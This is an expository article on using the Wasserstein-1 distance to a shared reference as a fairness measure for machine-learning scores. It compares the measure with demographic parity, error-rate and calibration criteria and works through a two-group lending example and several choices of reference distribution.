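# Wasserstein-1 distance to a shared reference as a fairness criterion in machine learning

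## Scores, groups and the fairness criteria being compared

Many machine learning models give each person a number, such as an estimated chance of repaying a loan. These numbers may run lower in one demographic group than in another, for instance when people are grouped by race or sex. The Wasserstein-1 distance to a shared reference measures that difference. For each group, it is the smallest average distance the group's numbers would have to move to match one common distribution. The criterion averages these distances over the groups, weighting each group by its share of the population. If the result is zero, knowing a person's number does not help in guessing their group. An auditor can report the result for a finished model, and a developer can train or adjust a model to reduce it.

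### From a score to a decision

A person's score is the number a model outputs for them. Scores here lie between 0 and 1 unless otherwise stated, and a higher score means that the predicted outcome is more likely. A decision-maker turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold. A lender, for example, approves everyone whose score exceeds the threshold and turns down the rest. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that no other rule does better than a threshold when the scores are true probabilities and accuracy is the only goal.

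US credit scores range from 300 to 850. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) studied 301,536 such scores from 2003 and took 620 as the usual cutoff for loans at the best rates. At that score, 18% of people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt within the following 18 to 24 months.

Thresholds can change, though. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, also used 620. Its automated system required a minimum score of 620 for a single borrower, or a minimum average median score of 620 for several people borrowing together, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score for loans* (2025). In mid-November 2025 the company dropped this rule, and the system now applies a minimum threshold from the company's own risk model, as Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains.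 An auditor who had checked fairness at 620 would have learned little about the new rule.

The gap between two groups' approval rates can depend heavily on the threshold. For example, a lender has applicants from groups A and B, with group frequencies (shares of the population) $p_A = 0.75$ and $p_B = 0.25$. The scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in group A and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in group B, with each score equally common within its group. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of group A and a quarter of group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. With the same applicants and model but a threshold of 0.35, the lender approves three quarters of A and still a quarter of B, so the gap doubles to 50 points.

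### Two ways to read a group's scores

A group's score distribution is how the scores of its members are spread: which scores occur, and how often. The distribution function gives, for each value $t$, the share of the group with a score of at most $t$. With $S$ for the score and $G$ for the group,

$$F_a(t) = P(S \le t \mid G = a).$$

For the two groups of applicants it takes these values:

| Value $t$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
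|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_A(t)$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| $F_B(t)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The function is constant between the listed values, so $F_B(0.5)$ is 0.75, the same as at 0.4. At threshold $t$, the lender approves the share of group $a$ that scores above $t$, which is $1 - F_a(t)$. The table therefore gives each group's approval rate at every threshold the lender could choose.

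The quantile function $Q_a$ reverses $F_a$, taking a rank between 0 and 1 and returning the score at that rank within group $a$. Formally, $Q_a(u)$ is the smallest score $t$ for which $F_a(t)$ is at least $u$.

| Rank $u$ | up to 0.25 | above 0.25, up to 0.5 | above 0.5, up to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_A(u)$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $Q_B(u)$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each column pairs two applicants who hold the same rank in their own groups. The median applicant scores 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Group B scores lower at every rank, and the gap is largest in the third column.

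### The standard criteria

Demographic parity holds when the lender approves the same share of every group at the threshold in use:

$$P(S > t \mid G = a) = P(S > t \mid G = b).$$

The lender in the example could equalize the two groups' pass rates at a threshold of 0.5 by adding 0.25 to every score in group B. Group B's scores would become 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85, and half of each group would pass. But if the lender later lowered the threshold to 0.3, all of group B would pass and only three quarters of group A would.

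Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, gave the name strong demographic parity to a condition without this weakness. It holds when every group has the same score distribution:

$$F_a(t) = F_b(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Approval rates then agree at any threshold. Equal average scores, a common and easier substitute, don't guarantee this. Group A averages 0.5 and group B 0.3, so adding 0.2 to group B's scores makes the averages equal. But at a threshold of 0.55, the lender would still approve half of group A and a quarter of group B.

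So far the definitions involve only scores and groups. The other two criteria also need the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for a person who repays and 0 for a person who doesn't. Error-rate parity compares people who have the same outcome:

$$P(S > t \mid Y = y, G = a) = P(S > t \mid Y = y, G = b).$$

If this holds for $y = 1$, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Hardt and colleagues call this equal opportunity. Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires the equation to hold for $y = 0$, so the same is true of people who would default.

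The best-known dispute over error rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that Broward County in Florida used before trial to estimate the risk that a defendant would offend again. Journalists at ProPublica found a false-positive rate of 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The false-negative rate was 28.0% for black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. Oneto and Chiappa (2020) recount in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that the tool's maker defended COMPAS by a different standard, arguing that at key thresholds, the defendants rated as risky went on to offend at similar rates in both groups.

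That defence belongs to the same family as calibration, which concerns what a given score means. A score is calibrated within groups when, among people given score $s$ in any group, a share $s$ has the predicted outcome:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = a) = s.$$

When scores are calibrated, 60% of applicants with a score of 0.6 repay, in both group A and group B. Benger and Ligett stress that if demographic parity or equalized odds holds for the whole score, it also holds for decisions made at any threshold, while the equal meaning that calibration gives scores generally does not carry over to decisions. Suppose the lender's scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5. In group A, half the approved applicants have a score of 0.6 and half have 0.8, so 70% of them repay. In group B, every approved applicant has a score of 0.6, so 60% repay. Approved applicants therefore repay at different rates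 in the two groups, even though applicants with the same score repay at the same rate.

The 2003 credit data show how much the choice of criterion can matter to a lender. Hardt and colleagues calculated the most profitable thresholds under each rule, assuming that a loan to a defaulter costs about four and a half times as much as a missed loan to someone who would have repaid. The baseline is the profit of a lender who can set a separate threshold for each racial group with no fairness constraint.

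| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The exact percentages depend on that cost ratio and on how well the scores predict default in each group. But the figure for demographic parity is low because, where repayment rates really differ between groups, equal approval rates force the lender to turn down some good risks or accept some bad ones. Even a perfect predictor would then violate demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues consider a serious flaw in the criterion.

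Oneto and Chiappa point out that if the recorded outcomes are themselves a product of unfair treatment, a perfect predictor satisfies error-rate parity and reproduces the unfairness in full. This can happen when police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and so record more offences there. Much of the disagreement between the criteria is about how far to trust the outcome data.

### The criterion as a formula

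The Wasserstein-1 criterion needs no outcome data. It turns strong demographic parity, which either holds or fails, into a quantity:

$$D = \sum_a p_a \, W_1(S_a, R).$$

$S_a$ is the score distribution of group $a$, and $R$ is the shared reference, the single distribution every group is compared with. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance scores must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The total $D$ is the frequency-weighted disparity, which for the lender is $0.75\,W_1(S_A, R) + 0.25\,W_1(S_B, R)$.

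$D$ is in the same units as the scores. If $D = 0.05$, matching every group's score distribution to the reference would require moving scores by an average of at least 0.05 per person across the whole population. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, so does $D$.

$W_1$ is never negative, and Jiang and colleagues note that it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. As long as every group has some members, $D$ is therefore zero exactly when each group's distribution equals $R$, which means all groups share one distribution. If the reference is computed from the groups themselves, as a mixture or a kind of average of them, then groups with identical distributions always give $D = 0$. But if a regulator fixes the reference in advance, the groups can have identical distributions that differ from the reference, so a positive $D$ does not prove that the groups differ from each other.

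### From people to features to scores

Earth mover's distance entered the fairness literature as a distance between groups of people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) assumes a metric $d(x, y)$ that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. To ensure that similar people are treated similarly, it requires that the chances of each outcome for $x$ and $y$ differ by no more than $d(x, y)$. A rule that meets this requirement can still treat groups unequally, and the earth mover's distance between the groups limits how unequally. This distance is the smallest average $d(x, y)$ that can be achieved by matching members of one group with members of the other. The gap in outcomes between the groups can't exceed it, and if $d$ never exceeds 1, some rule that meets the requirement produces a gap exactly that large.

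Their loan example illustrates the theorem. A minority forms 10% of the population. The metric divides everybody into two clusters, roughly by credit score, and the lower cluster holds 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. Suppose the distance between two people is 0 within a cluster and 1 across clusters. Matching the two groups' distributions then means moving 80% of the minority from the lower cluster to the upper one, so the earth mover's distance is 0.8. A lender can show its better offer only to the upper cluster, reaching 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, without treating any two similar people differently.

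Dwork and colleagues did not consider equal group outcomes sufficient for fairness, because a firm can meet a parity rule by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group and later cite their failures as a reason to stop choosing from that group. The same objection applies to any criterion that uses only scores and groups, including $D$.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) came closer to the present criterion by moving distributions together. It started from a rule of thumb in US employment practice that treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is 80% or less of another's. (At a threshold of 0.5, group B's approval rate is half of group A's.) Its method changed the data before any model used it. For each numerical feature, the method found a person's rank within their own group, looked up the value at that rank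 in every group, and replaced the person's value with the median of those values.

In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75, and everyone keeps their rank within their own group. A man with 500 and a woman with 750, each two standard deviations above their group's average, both end up with 625.

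The paper called the common target a "median" distribution and proved that it has the smallest possible sum of earth mover's distances to the groups. The sum is unweighted, so a group of a hundred people counts as much as a group of a million.

Repairing features one at a time can also leave group differences in how the features combine. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" for half the people in both groups, but the two answers always agree in one group and always differ in the other. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both groups, yet a model that checks whether the answers agree can tell the groups apart every time and score them differently.

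Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by working on the scores themselves. Most earlier fairness research of this kind had moved the inputs of models, according to a follow-up paper, *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The weights $p_a$ come from the question in the 2019 paper: if every group must have the same score distribution, which distribution changes the fewest decisions when the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1? Moving a score from 0.3 to 0.4 changes a decision only if the threshold falls between the two, which happens a tenth of the time, so the expected number of changed decisions equals the distance moved. For the same average movement, a group with three times as many members contributes three times as many changes. Across the population, the expected share of changed decisions is $D$, and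 the best common distribution is the reference that makes $D$ smallest.

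## What the Wasserstein-1 distance between two score distributions measures

$D$ is a weighted average of Wasserstein-1 distances, so interpreting it requires knowing what one of them measures. The simplest case compares the score distributions of the lender's two groups directly, without a shared reference.

### The cheapest way to pair scores

A transport plan from group A to group B lists where each score in group A goes and what share of the group makes each move, so that the results follow group B's distribution. Its cost is the average distance moved. $W_1$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

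$$W_1(S_A, S_B) = \min_{\pi} \; E_{\pi}|X - Y|.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all plans, and each pair consists of a score $X$ from group A and a score $Y$ from group B. Each group in the example has four equally common scores, so a plan can pair each score in A with a different score in B. The table shows three such plans.

| Group A score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
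| Partner, equal ranks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Partner, opposite ranks | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Partner, shared scores stay put | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the first row the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.2. No plan has a lower average, so $W_1(S_A, S_B) = 0.2$. The last row also averages 0.2, but half the group doesn't move and the applicant with 0.8 drops by 0.5. $W_1$ is the smallest possible average movement, so it doesn't always determine who has to move. The Wasserstein-2 distance squares each movement, so the long drop counts for more and the equal-rank pairing is the only optimal plan.

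Real groups usually differ in size, so their members can't be paired one to one, and a plan has to split scores. If one group has four people and the other has five, each score in the first group is matched to one and a quarter scores in the second. Gaspard Monge's original 1781 version of the problem sent each point to a single destination, and Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 reformulation allowed splitting. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) reprints a note in which the mathematician Cédric Villani calls the name "very questionable", because several people found the distance independently, including Gini and Kantorovich before Wasserstein.

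### Why equal ranks win

Checking every possible plan would be hopeless for large groups. With scores on a line it's also unnecessary, because pairing equal ranks is always among the cheapest plans. De Angelis and Gray's proof rests on counting the pairs that straddle a value $t$, meaning that one score is at most $t$ and the other is above it. A pair with scores 0.2 and 0.6 straddles every $t$ from 0.2 up to 0.6. That stretch has length 0.4, the same as the distance between the two scores. The average distance of any plan is therefore the share of pairs that straddle $t$, added up over all $t$:

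$$E_{\pi}|X - Y| = \int_0^1 \big( F_A(t) + F_B(t) - 2P_{\pi}(X \le t, \, Y \le t) \big) \, dt.$$

The choice of plan affects only the last term, the share of pairs with both scores at or below $t$. This share can't exceed the smaller of $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$. At $t = 0.5$, for example, half of group A and three quarters of group B score at or below $t$. At most half the pairs can therefore have both scores at or below 0.5, and at least a quarter must have one score at or below 0.5 and the other above it. Pairing equal ranks reaches the limit at every $t$, so no other plan can give a smaller average distance between paired scores.

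When the last term is as large as possible, the expression in brackets shrinks to $|F_A(t) - F_B(t)|$. This gives two ways to calculate the distance without searching for a plan:

$$W_1(S_A, S_B) = \int_0^1 |Q_A(u) - Q_B(u)| \, du = \int_0^1 |F_A(t) - F_B(t)| \, dt.$$

The first integral is the average gap between scores of equal rank, which the first row of the table already gave as 0.2. The second is the area between the two distribution functions:

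| Values of $t$ | Width | $F_A$ | $F_B$ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 |

The areas add up to 0.2 again. Jiang and colleagues use a graph of the two distribution functions to explain why the integrals agree. Both measure the same region, one by slicing it horizontally and the other by slicing it vertically. Their proof assumes that the distribution functions are smooth and strictly increasing. The lender's groups don't meet this assumption, but the straddling argument covers them too.

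Calculating the distance takes little more than sorting the scores. *findr* (2026), a method for credit-risk models, uses sorting to compute the distance between groups' scores exactly during training.

If one group scores at least as high as the other at every rank, the absolute values make no difference and $W_1$ equals the gap between the group averages, as it does here (0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2). Otherwise $W_1$ is larger than the gap in averages. For example, adding 0.2 to every score in group B makes the averages equal, but the gaps at equal ranks are then 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, so $W_1$ is 0.05.

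### Approval gaps and changed decisions

At threshold $t$, $|F_A(t) - F_B(t)|$ is also the gap between the two groups' approval rates. The area between the distribution functions is therefore the average gap when the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. In the example, the gap is 25 percentage points over 60% of the range, 50 points over another 10%, and zero over the rest, so the average is 20 points.

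Proposition 1 in Jiang and colleagues' paper adds a third quantity and proves that all three are equal:

1. the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' scores
2. the gap in approval rates, averaged over uniformly distributed thresholds
3. the expected share of decisions that change when the cheapest plan moves one group's scores onto the other's

The second follows from the area formula, and the third follows because, as noted earlier, the chance of a changed decision equals the distance the score moves.

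Suppose the approval threshold is 0.35 and the lender gives everyone in group B the group A score of the same rank. The applicants with 0.2 and 0.3 move up to 0.4 and 0.6, and both gain approval. This changes half of group B's decisions, exactly enough to close the 50-point gap in approval rates. If the lender matched opposite ranks instead, all four decisions would change. Three applicants would gain approval, and the one with 0.6 would fall to 0.2 and lose it. Group B's approval rate would still be 75%, so two of the four changes would be unnecessary. Averaged over all thresholds, matching equal ranks changes 20% of group B's decisions, while matching opposite ranks changes 40%.

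No lender picks a threshold at random from the whole range, so the uniform average is best understood as representing ignorance about which threshold the lender will use. For cases where more is known, *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) replaces the uniform average with any other weighting of the thresholds. A lender that is certain to choose a threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 should expect a gap of 50 points, not 20. With such a weighting, the average gap no longer equals the average distance that scores must move.

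### What the distance guarantees for gradual benefits

Some lenders also use scores to set interest rates or credit limits. A second definition of $W_1$, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, covers these uses. As Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2025), in *Wasserstein medians*, state it for distributions in general, it becomes for scores

$$W_1(S_A, S_B) = \max_{u} \; \big( E[u(S_A)] - E[u(S_B)] \big),$$

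where $u$ ranges over all 1-Lipschitz functions. These are the functions whose value never changes by more than the score does: $|u(x) - u(y)| \le |x - y|$.

The function $u$ can be read as a benefit that depends on the score. Under any plan, the benefits of two paired people differ by no more than the distance between their scores, so the average benefits of the two groups differ by no more than the average distance between paired scores. The minimum of this average distance over all plans is $W_1$, so no such benefit can produce a larger gap. The harder half of the theorem is that some benefit always produces a gap of exactly $W_1$.

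We can use the formula to check that $W_1 = 0.2$ in the example. The equal-rank plan moves scores by an average of 0.2, so $W_1$ is at most 0.2. The benefit $u(s) = s$ averages 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so $W_1$ is at least 0.2.

It also limits the difference in the groups' average prices. Under any price schedule in which the lender's interest rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points for each 0.01 of score, the groups' average rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea to limit unequal treatment, but apply it to people and a similarity metric instead of scores. The distance gives no such limit for an approval threshold, because the benefit jumps from nothing to a loan at a single score.

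### Comparison with other distances

$W_1$ isn't the only way to measure a departure from strong demographic parity. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, list it next to two alternatives, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and total variation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest value of $|F_A(t) - F_B(t)|$, which is the approval gap at the worst possible threshold. Total variation is the largest difference in the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of scores. A third alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities:

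$$\mathrm{KL}(S_A \,\|\, S_B) = \sum_s P(S_A = s) \log \frac{P(S_A = s)}{P(S_B = s)}.$$

It is infinite as soon as group A has a score that never occurs in group B.

For the lender's groups, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5, reached at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4. Total variation is also 0.5, because half of group A scores 0.4 or 0.8 and nobody in group B does. To turn this difference into a gap in approval rates, the lender would have to approve people who score 0.4 or 0.8 and refuse those who score 0.6, which no sensible lender would do. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions.

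The distances differ most when two groups have no scores in common. This is normal with real data, because a model that outputs many decimal places rarely gives two people exactly the same score. Jiang and colleagues chose Wasserstein distances partly for this reason. The table compares three invented pairs of groups. In the first pair, one group's scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.02, ..., 0.98 and the other's over 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99.

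| Distance | Interleaved scores | All at 0.50, all at 0.51 | All at 0.10, all at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence don't distinguish the three cases, because they compare probabilities score by score and don't account for how far apart the scores are. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes a similar problem with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of Kullback–Leibler that is always finite. As two bell curves move apart, it approaches its maximum of $\log 2$ and then barely changes, while $W_1$ keeps growing with the distance between them.

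These distances can also change a lot when scores change slightly. If a software update changed group B's scores from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.201 and 0.601, total variation between the lender's groups would jump from 0.5 to 1, while $W_1$ would only fall from 0.2 to 0.1995.

The middle column shows the case against $W_1$. With a threshold of 0.505, a lender would approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1. $W_1$ is 0.01 because only 1% of possible thresholds separate the groups this way. For scores between 0 and 1, $W_1$ never exceeds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, because $W_1$ is the average difference in approval rates across thresholds and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest. Bounding the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by $W_1$ requires an assumption. According to *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*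 (2023), if one distribution has a density that never exceeds $C$, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at most $\sqrt{2C\,W_1}$. This bound doesn't apply when each group's members all share one score, because neither distribution has a density.

### Dependence on the scale of the scores

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies $W_1$ by ten. Dividing $W_1$ by the range of possible scores removes this dependence on scale. Credit scores from 300 to 850 have a range of 550, so a distance of 55 points corresponds to an average gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points across all thresholds in that range.

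Other changes of scale are harder to undo. Suppose the lender's software replaces every score $s$ between 0.1 and 0.8 with $0.45 + 0.1s$, and stretches the ends of the scale so that scores can still run from 0 to 1. The applicants' scores now lie between 0.46 and 0.53, in the same order as before. With a threshold of 0.485, the lender approves exactly the people it used to approve with 0.35, and the gap is still 50 points. But $W_1$ has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02.

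Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, warn in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2024) that a dishonest company could use this trick to hide a disparity. They point out that the problem also arises without bad intent. Users of logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, can report either a probability or its log-odds, which rank people identically but give different distances.

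Their solution is to weight thresholds by how common each score is in the population. In effect, the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen person:

$$\text{standardised gap} = E_{t \sim S} \, |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|.$$

The result here depends only on the order of the scores, so changes that preserve the order don't affect it. For the lender, whose applicants are three quarters group A, the result is 0.219 both before and after the squeeze.

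Becker and colleagues show that the standardised gap is itself the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' percentile ranks in the whole population. Franks and Miroshnikov point out that these ranks need to be defined carefully when people have tied scores. If a person's rank is the share of the population scoring at or below them, the distance between the lender's groups is 0.281. Counting only the people who score strictly lower gives the correct distance, 0.219.

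Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, list dependence on scale among the properties that a bias measure ought to have. One of their examples is income, where the size of the difference between two groups is what matters. Becker and colleagues reply in effect that whoever uses a score will adapt to its scale, so changing the scale doesn't change how anyone is treated. This argument is convincing for a lender who only applies a threshold and can move it, but much less so when a fixed formula turns the score into a price, because compressing the scores then reduces the differences in price.

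### Comparison with ROC-based measures

Becker and colleagues compared their standardised measures with a popular alternative based on ROC curves. A ROC curve plots a model's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold varies, showing how well the scores separate people with different outcomes. The ROC-based measure is the average vertical gap between two groups' curves. A second version, the cross-ROC measure, compares people who had the good outcome in one group to people who had the bad outcome in the other.

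To make the comparison fair, Becker and colleagues applied their own measure to people with the same outcome, so the results are average gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, not in approval rates. One test compared black and white defendants using the COMPAS scores of 7,214 people, reversed so that a high score is favourable. Another compared women and men using a logistic regression that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, trained on the Adult dataset of 32,561 people.

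| Measure | COMPAS, by race | Adult, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Average true-positive gap | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Average false-positive gap | 0.154 | 0.164 |
| ROC | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| Cross-ROC | 0.273 | 0.205 |

On COMPAS, the ROC measure was close to zero and not statistically significant. But among defendants with the same outcome, black defendants received favourable scores less often than white defendants, by about 16 percentage points on average. On Adult, 98% of the ROC difference was in women's favour, even though women had lower true-positive and false-positive rates at every shared threshold.

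A ROC curve describes one group at a time. If a model subtracted 0.1 from every score in group B, that group's curve would stay the same, because each point on it would correspond to a threshold 0.1 lower. But a lender that used one threshold for everyone would approve fewer people from group B.

The cross-ROC measure detected both disparities, but it can miss others. When Becker and colleagues simulated moving the two groups' good-outcome scores further and further apart, neither ROC measure reflected the growing difference. Once everyone with a good outcome scores above everyone with a bad one, all the curves are perfect, however large the gap between the groups. Becker and colleagues also proved that if both of their gaps are zero, both ROC measures are zero, but both ROC measures can be zero when at least one of their gaps is not.

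This is consistent with the ROC result on COMPAS, which shows only that the scores separated the two outcomes about equally well in each group.

### Which group comes out ahead

Because $W_1(S_A, S_B) = W_1(S_B, S_A)$, the distance alone doesn't show which group has the higher scores. There isn't always a single answer, since one group may do better at low thresholds and the other at high ones.

Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover, split the distance into two parts. One part adds up the approval gaps at all thresholds that favour group A, and the other does the same for group B:

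$$W^{A} = \int_0^1 \max\big(F_B(t) - F_A(t), 0\big) \, dt, \qquad W^{B} = \int_0^1 \max\big(F_A(t) - F_B(t), 0\big) \, dt.$$

The two parts add up to $W_1$, and their difference, $W^A - W^B$, is the gap between the groups' average scores. If a high score is unfavorable, as with a predicted risk of default, the two parts swap roles. Adding up the score gaps at equal ranks gives the same two totals, so an auditor can use either ranks or thresholds.

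The lender's earlier attempts to help group B show what the split adds.

| Change to group B's scores | $W_1$ | Part favouring A | Part favouring B | Gap in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Add 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Add 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | −0.05 |

Adding 0.2 equalizes the averages only because the two parts cancel. Group B now has the higher approval rate at a threshold of 0.25, and group A has the higher rate at 0.55. Adding 0.25, which equalized approval rates at a threshold of 0.5, mostly reverses the direction of the disparity. If the lender looked only at $W_1$, it would see just a smaller disparity of the same kind.

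The split also applies to a group's distance to a shared reference. One part covers the thresholds where the group's approval rate is higher than the reference's, and the other covers the thresholds where it is lower.

Becker and colleagues use a similar split. In one test, they trained a logistic regression on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 borrowers, once with the borrower's sex as an input and once without it. With sex included, the average true-positive gap between women and men was 0.083, and 99% of it was to women's disadvantage. Removing sex reduced the gap to 0.048, but 93% of it was now in women's favour. The test set was small, and the second gap was well within what chance could produce ($p = 0.32$).

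## Choosing the shared reference and weighting groups by frequency

The Wasserstein-1 distance between the lender's two groups is 0.2, but $D$ also depends on the reference and on how many people are in each group. For the same applicants and scores, four plausible references give values of $D$ from 0.05 to 0.15.

### Why the weights are group frequencies

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 750 in group A and 250 in group B, and wants both groups to have the same score distribution. It could give each person in group B the group A score at the same percentile, which would move those 250 scores by 0.2 on average. If the decision threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this would change an expected 50 decisions (250 × 0.2). Moving group A's scores to group B's distribution instead would also shift them by 0.2 on average, but with 750 people in group A, it would change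 an expected 150 decisions.

Jiang and colleagues derive the weights from the expected share of changed decisions. A randomly chosen person belongs to group $a$ with probability $p_a$, and moving that group's scores to $R$ changes the person's decision with probability $W_1(S_a, R)$, so the expected share is $D$.

The derivation assumes that every person belongs to exactly one group, so the lender can choose how to move each group's scores without affecting the others. An auditor interested in both race and sex therefore has to combine them into a single set of groups. For the Adult dataset, Jiang and colleagues used four groups: black women, white women, black men and white men.

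Because $D$ counts decisions, the frequencies must be shares of the people the model scores, not of the general population. This is awkward if the lender's reputation deters people in group B from applying. If their share of applicants falls from 25% to 10%, moving group B onto group A's distribution changes 2% of decisions instead of 5%, even if the score distribution within each group stays the same.

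Oneto and Chiappa use the same weights for regression models, whose output is itself the prediction (of an income, for example). They penalize the square of each movement, so large movements count disproportionately, and this leads to a different reference.

### Four candidates for the reference

The simplest candidate is the pooled distribution, which is the score distribution of the whole population:

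$$F_P(t) = \sum_a p_a F_a(t).$$

An auditor can compute the pooled score distribution directly from the scores, without solving an optimization problem. If the lender moved every group onto it, the overall distribution of scores would stay the same, so the lender would approve as many people as before at every threshold. But to match it exactly, the lender would have to give different scores to some applicants who now share one. A quarter of the group A applicants with a score of 0.2 would drop to 0.1, and the rest would stay at 0.2.

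The W1 barycenter is the distribution that makes $D$ as small as possible, which is why Jiang and colleagues recommend it.

The W2 barycenter instead minimizes the weighted average of squared Wasserstein-2 distances. According to the textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), moving every group to this distribution achieves parity with the smallest expected squared change in score. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) discusses the barycenter as a target for repairing a model's input data. For a single numerical feature, the paper describes the target's quantile function as the mean of the groups' quantile functions.

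A regulator or lender could also set a target from outside. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) includes such a target in a method for building a small synthetic dataset to stand in for a large one. In every group, the share of people with each outcome must be within a chosen fraction of a target share. For example, with a target approval rate of 40% and a tolerance of one tenth, every group's rate must lie between 36% and 44%. The rule applies to outcomes in a dataset, not scores, and to each group separately, however small.

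For the lender's applicants, the four candidates compare as follows. The outside target is an invented one, with four equally common scores.

| Reference | Scores | Average | Distance from A | Distance from B | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled distribution | all six existing scores | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| W1 barycenter | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| W2 barycenter | 0.175, 0.35, 0.525, 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
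| Outside target | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The choice of reference also affects how many people get loans if the lender adjusts scores to match it. With a threshold of 0.55, the lender currently approves 44% of applicants. Matching the pooled distribution would keep the approval rate at 44%, while matching the W1 barycenter would raise it to 50%. Matching the W2 barycenter would lower it to 25%, even though the average score would stay the same.

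The outside target in the table lies above both groups at every rank. Each group's distance is then the gap between the target's average and its own, so $D$ is the target's average minus the population's (0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15). $D$ therefore does not measure inequality between the groups. If the lender took 0.05 off every score in group A and added 0.15 to every score in group B, the distance between the groups would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, but $D$ would still be 0.15. Such a target is better suited to showing whether a model meets an absolute standard.

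The reference used to measure a disparity can differ from the target used to remove it. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package that measures unfairness against the pooled distribution but corrects scores by moving them to the W2 barycenter. The two choices are compatible because once all groups have the same distribution, the pooled distribution equals it and the measured unfairness is zero.

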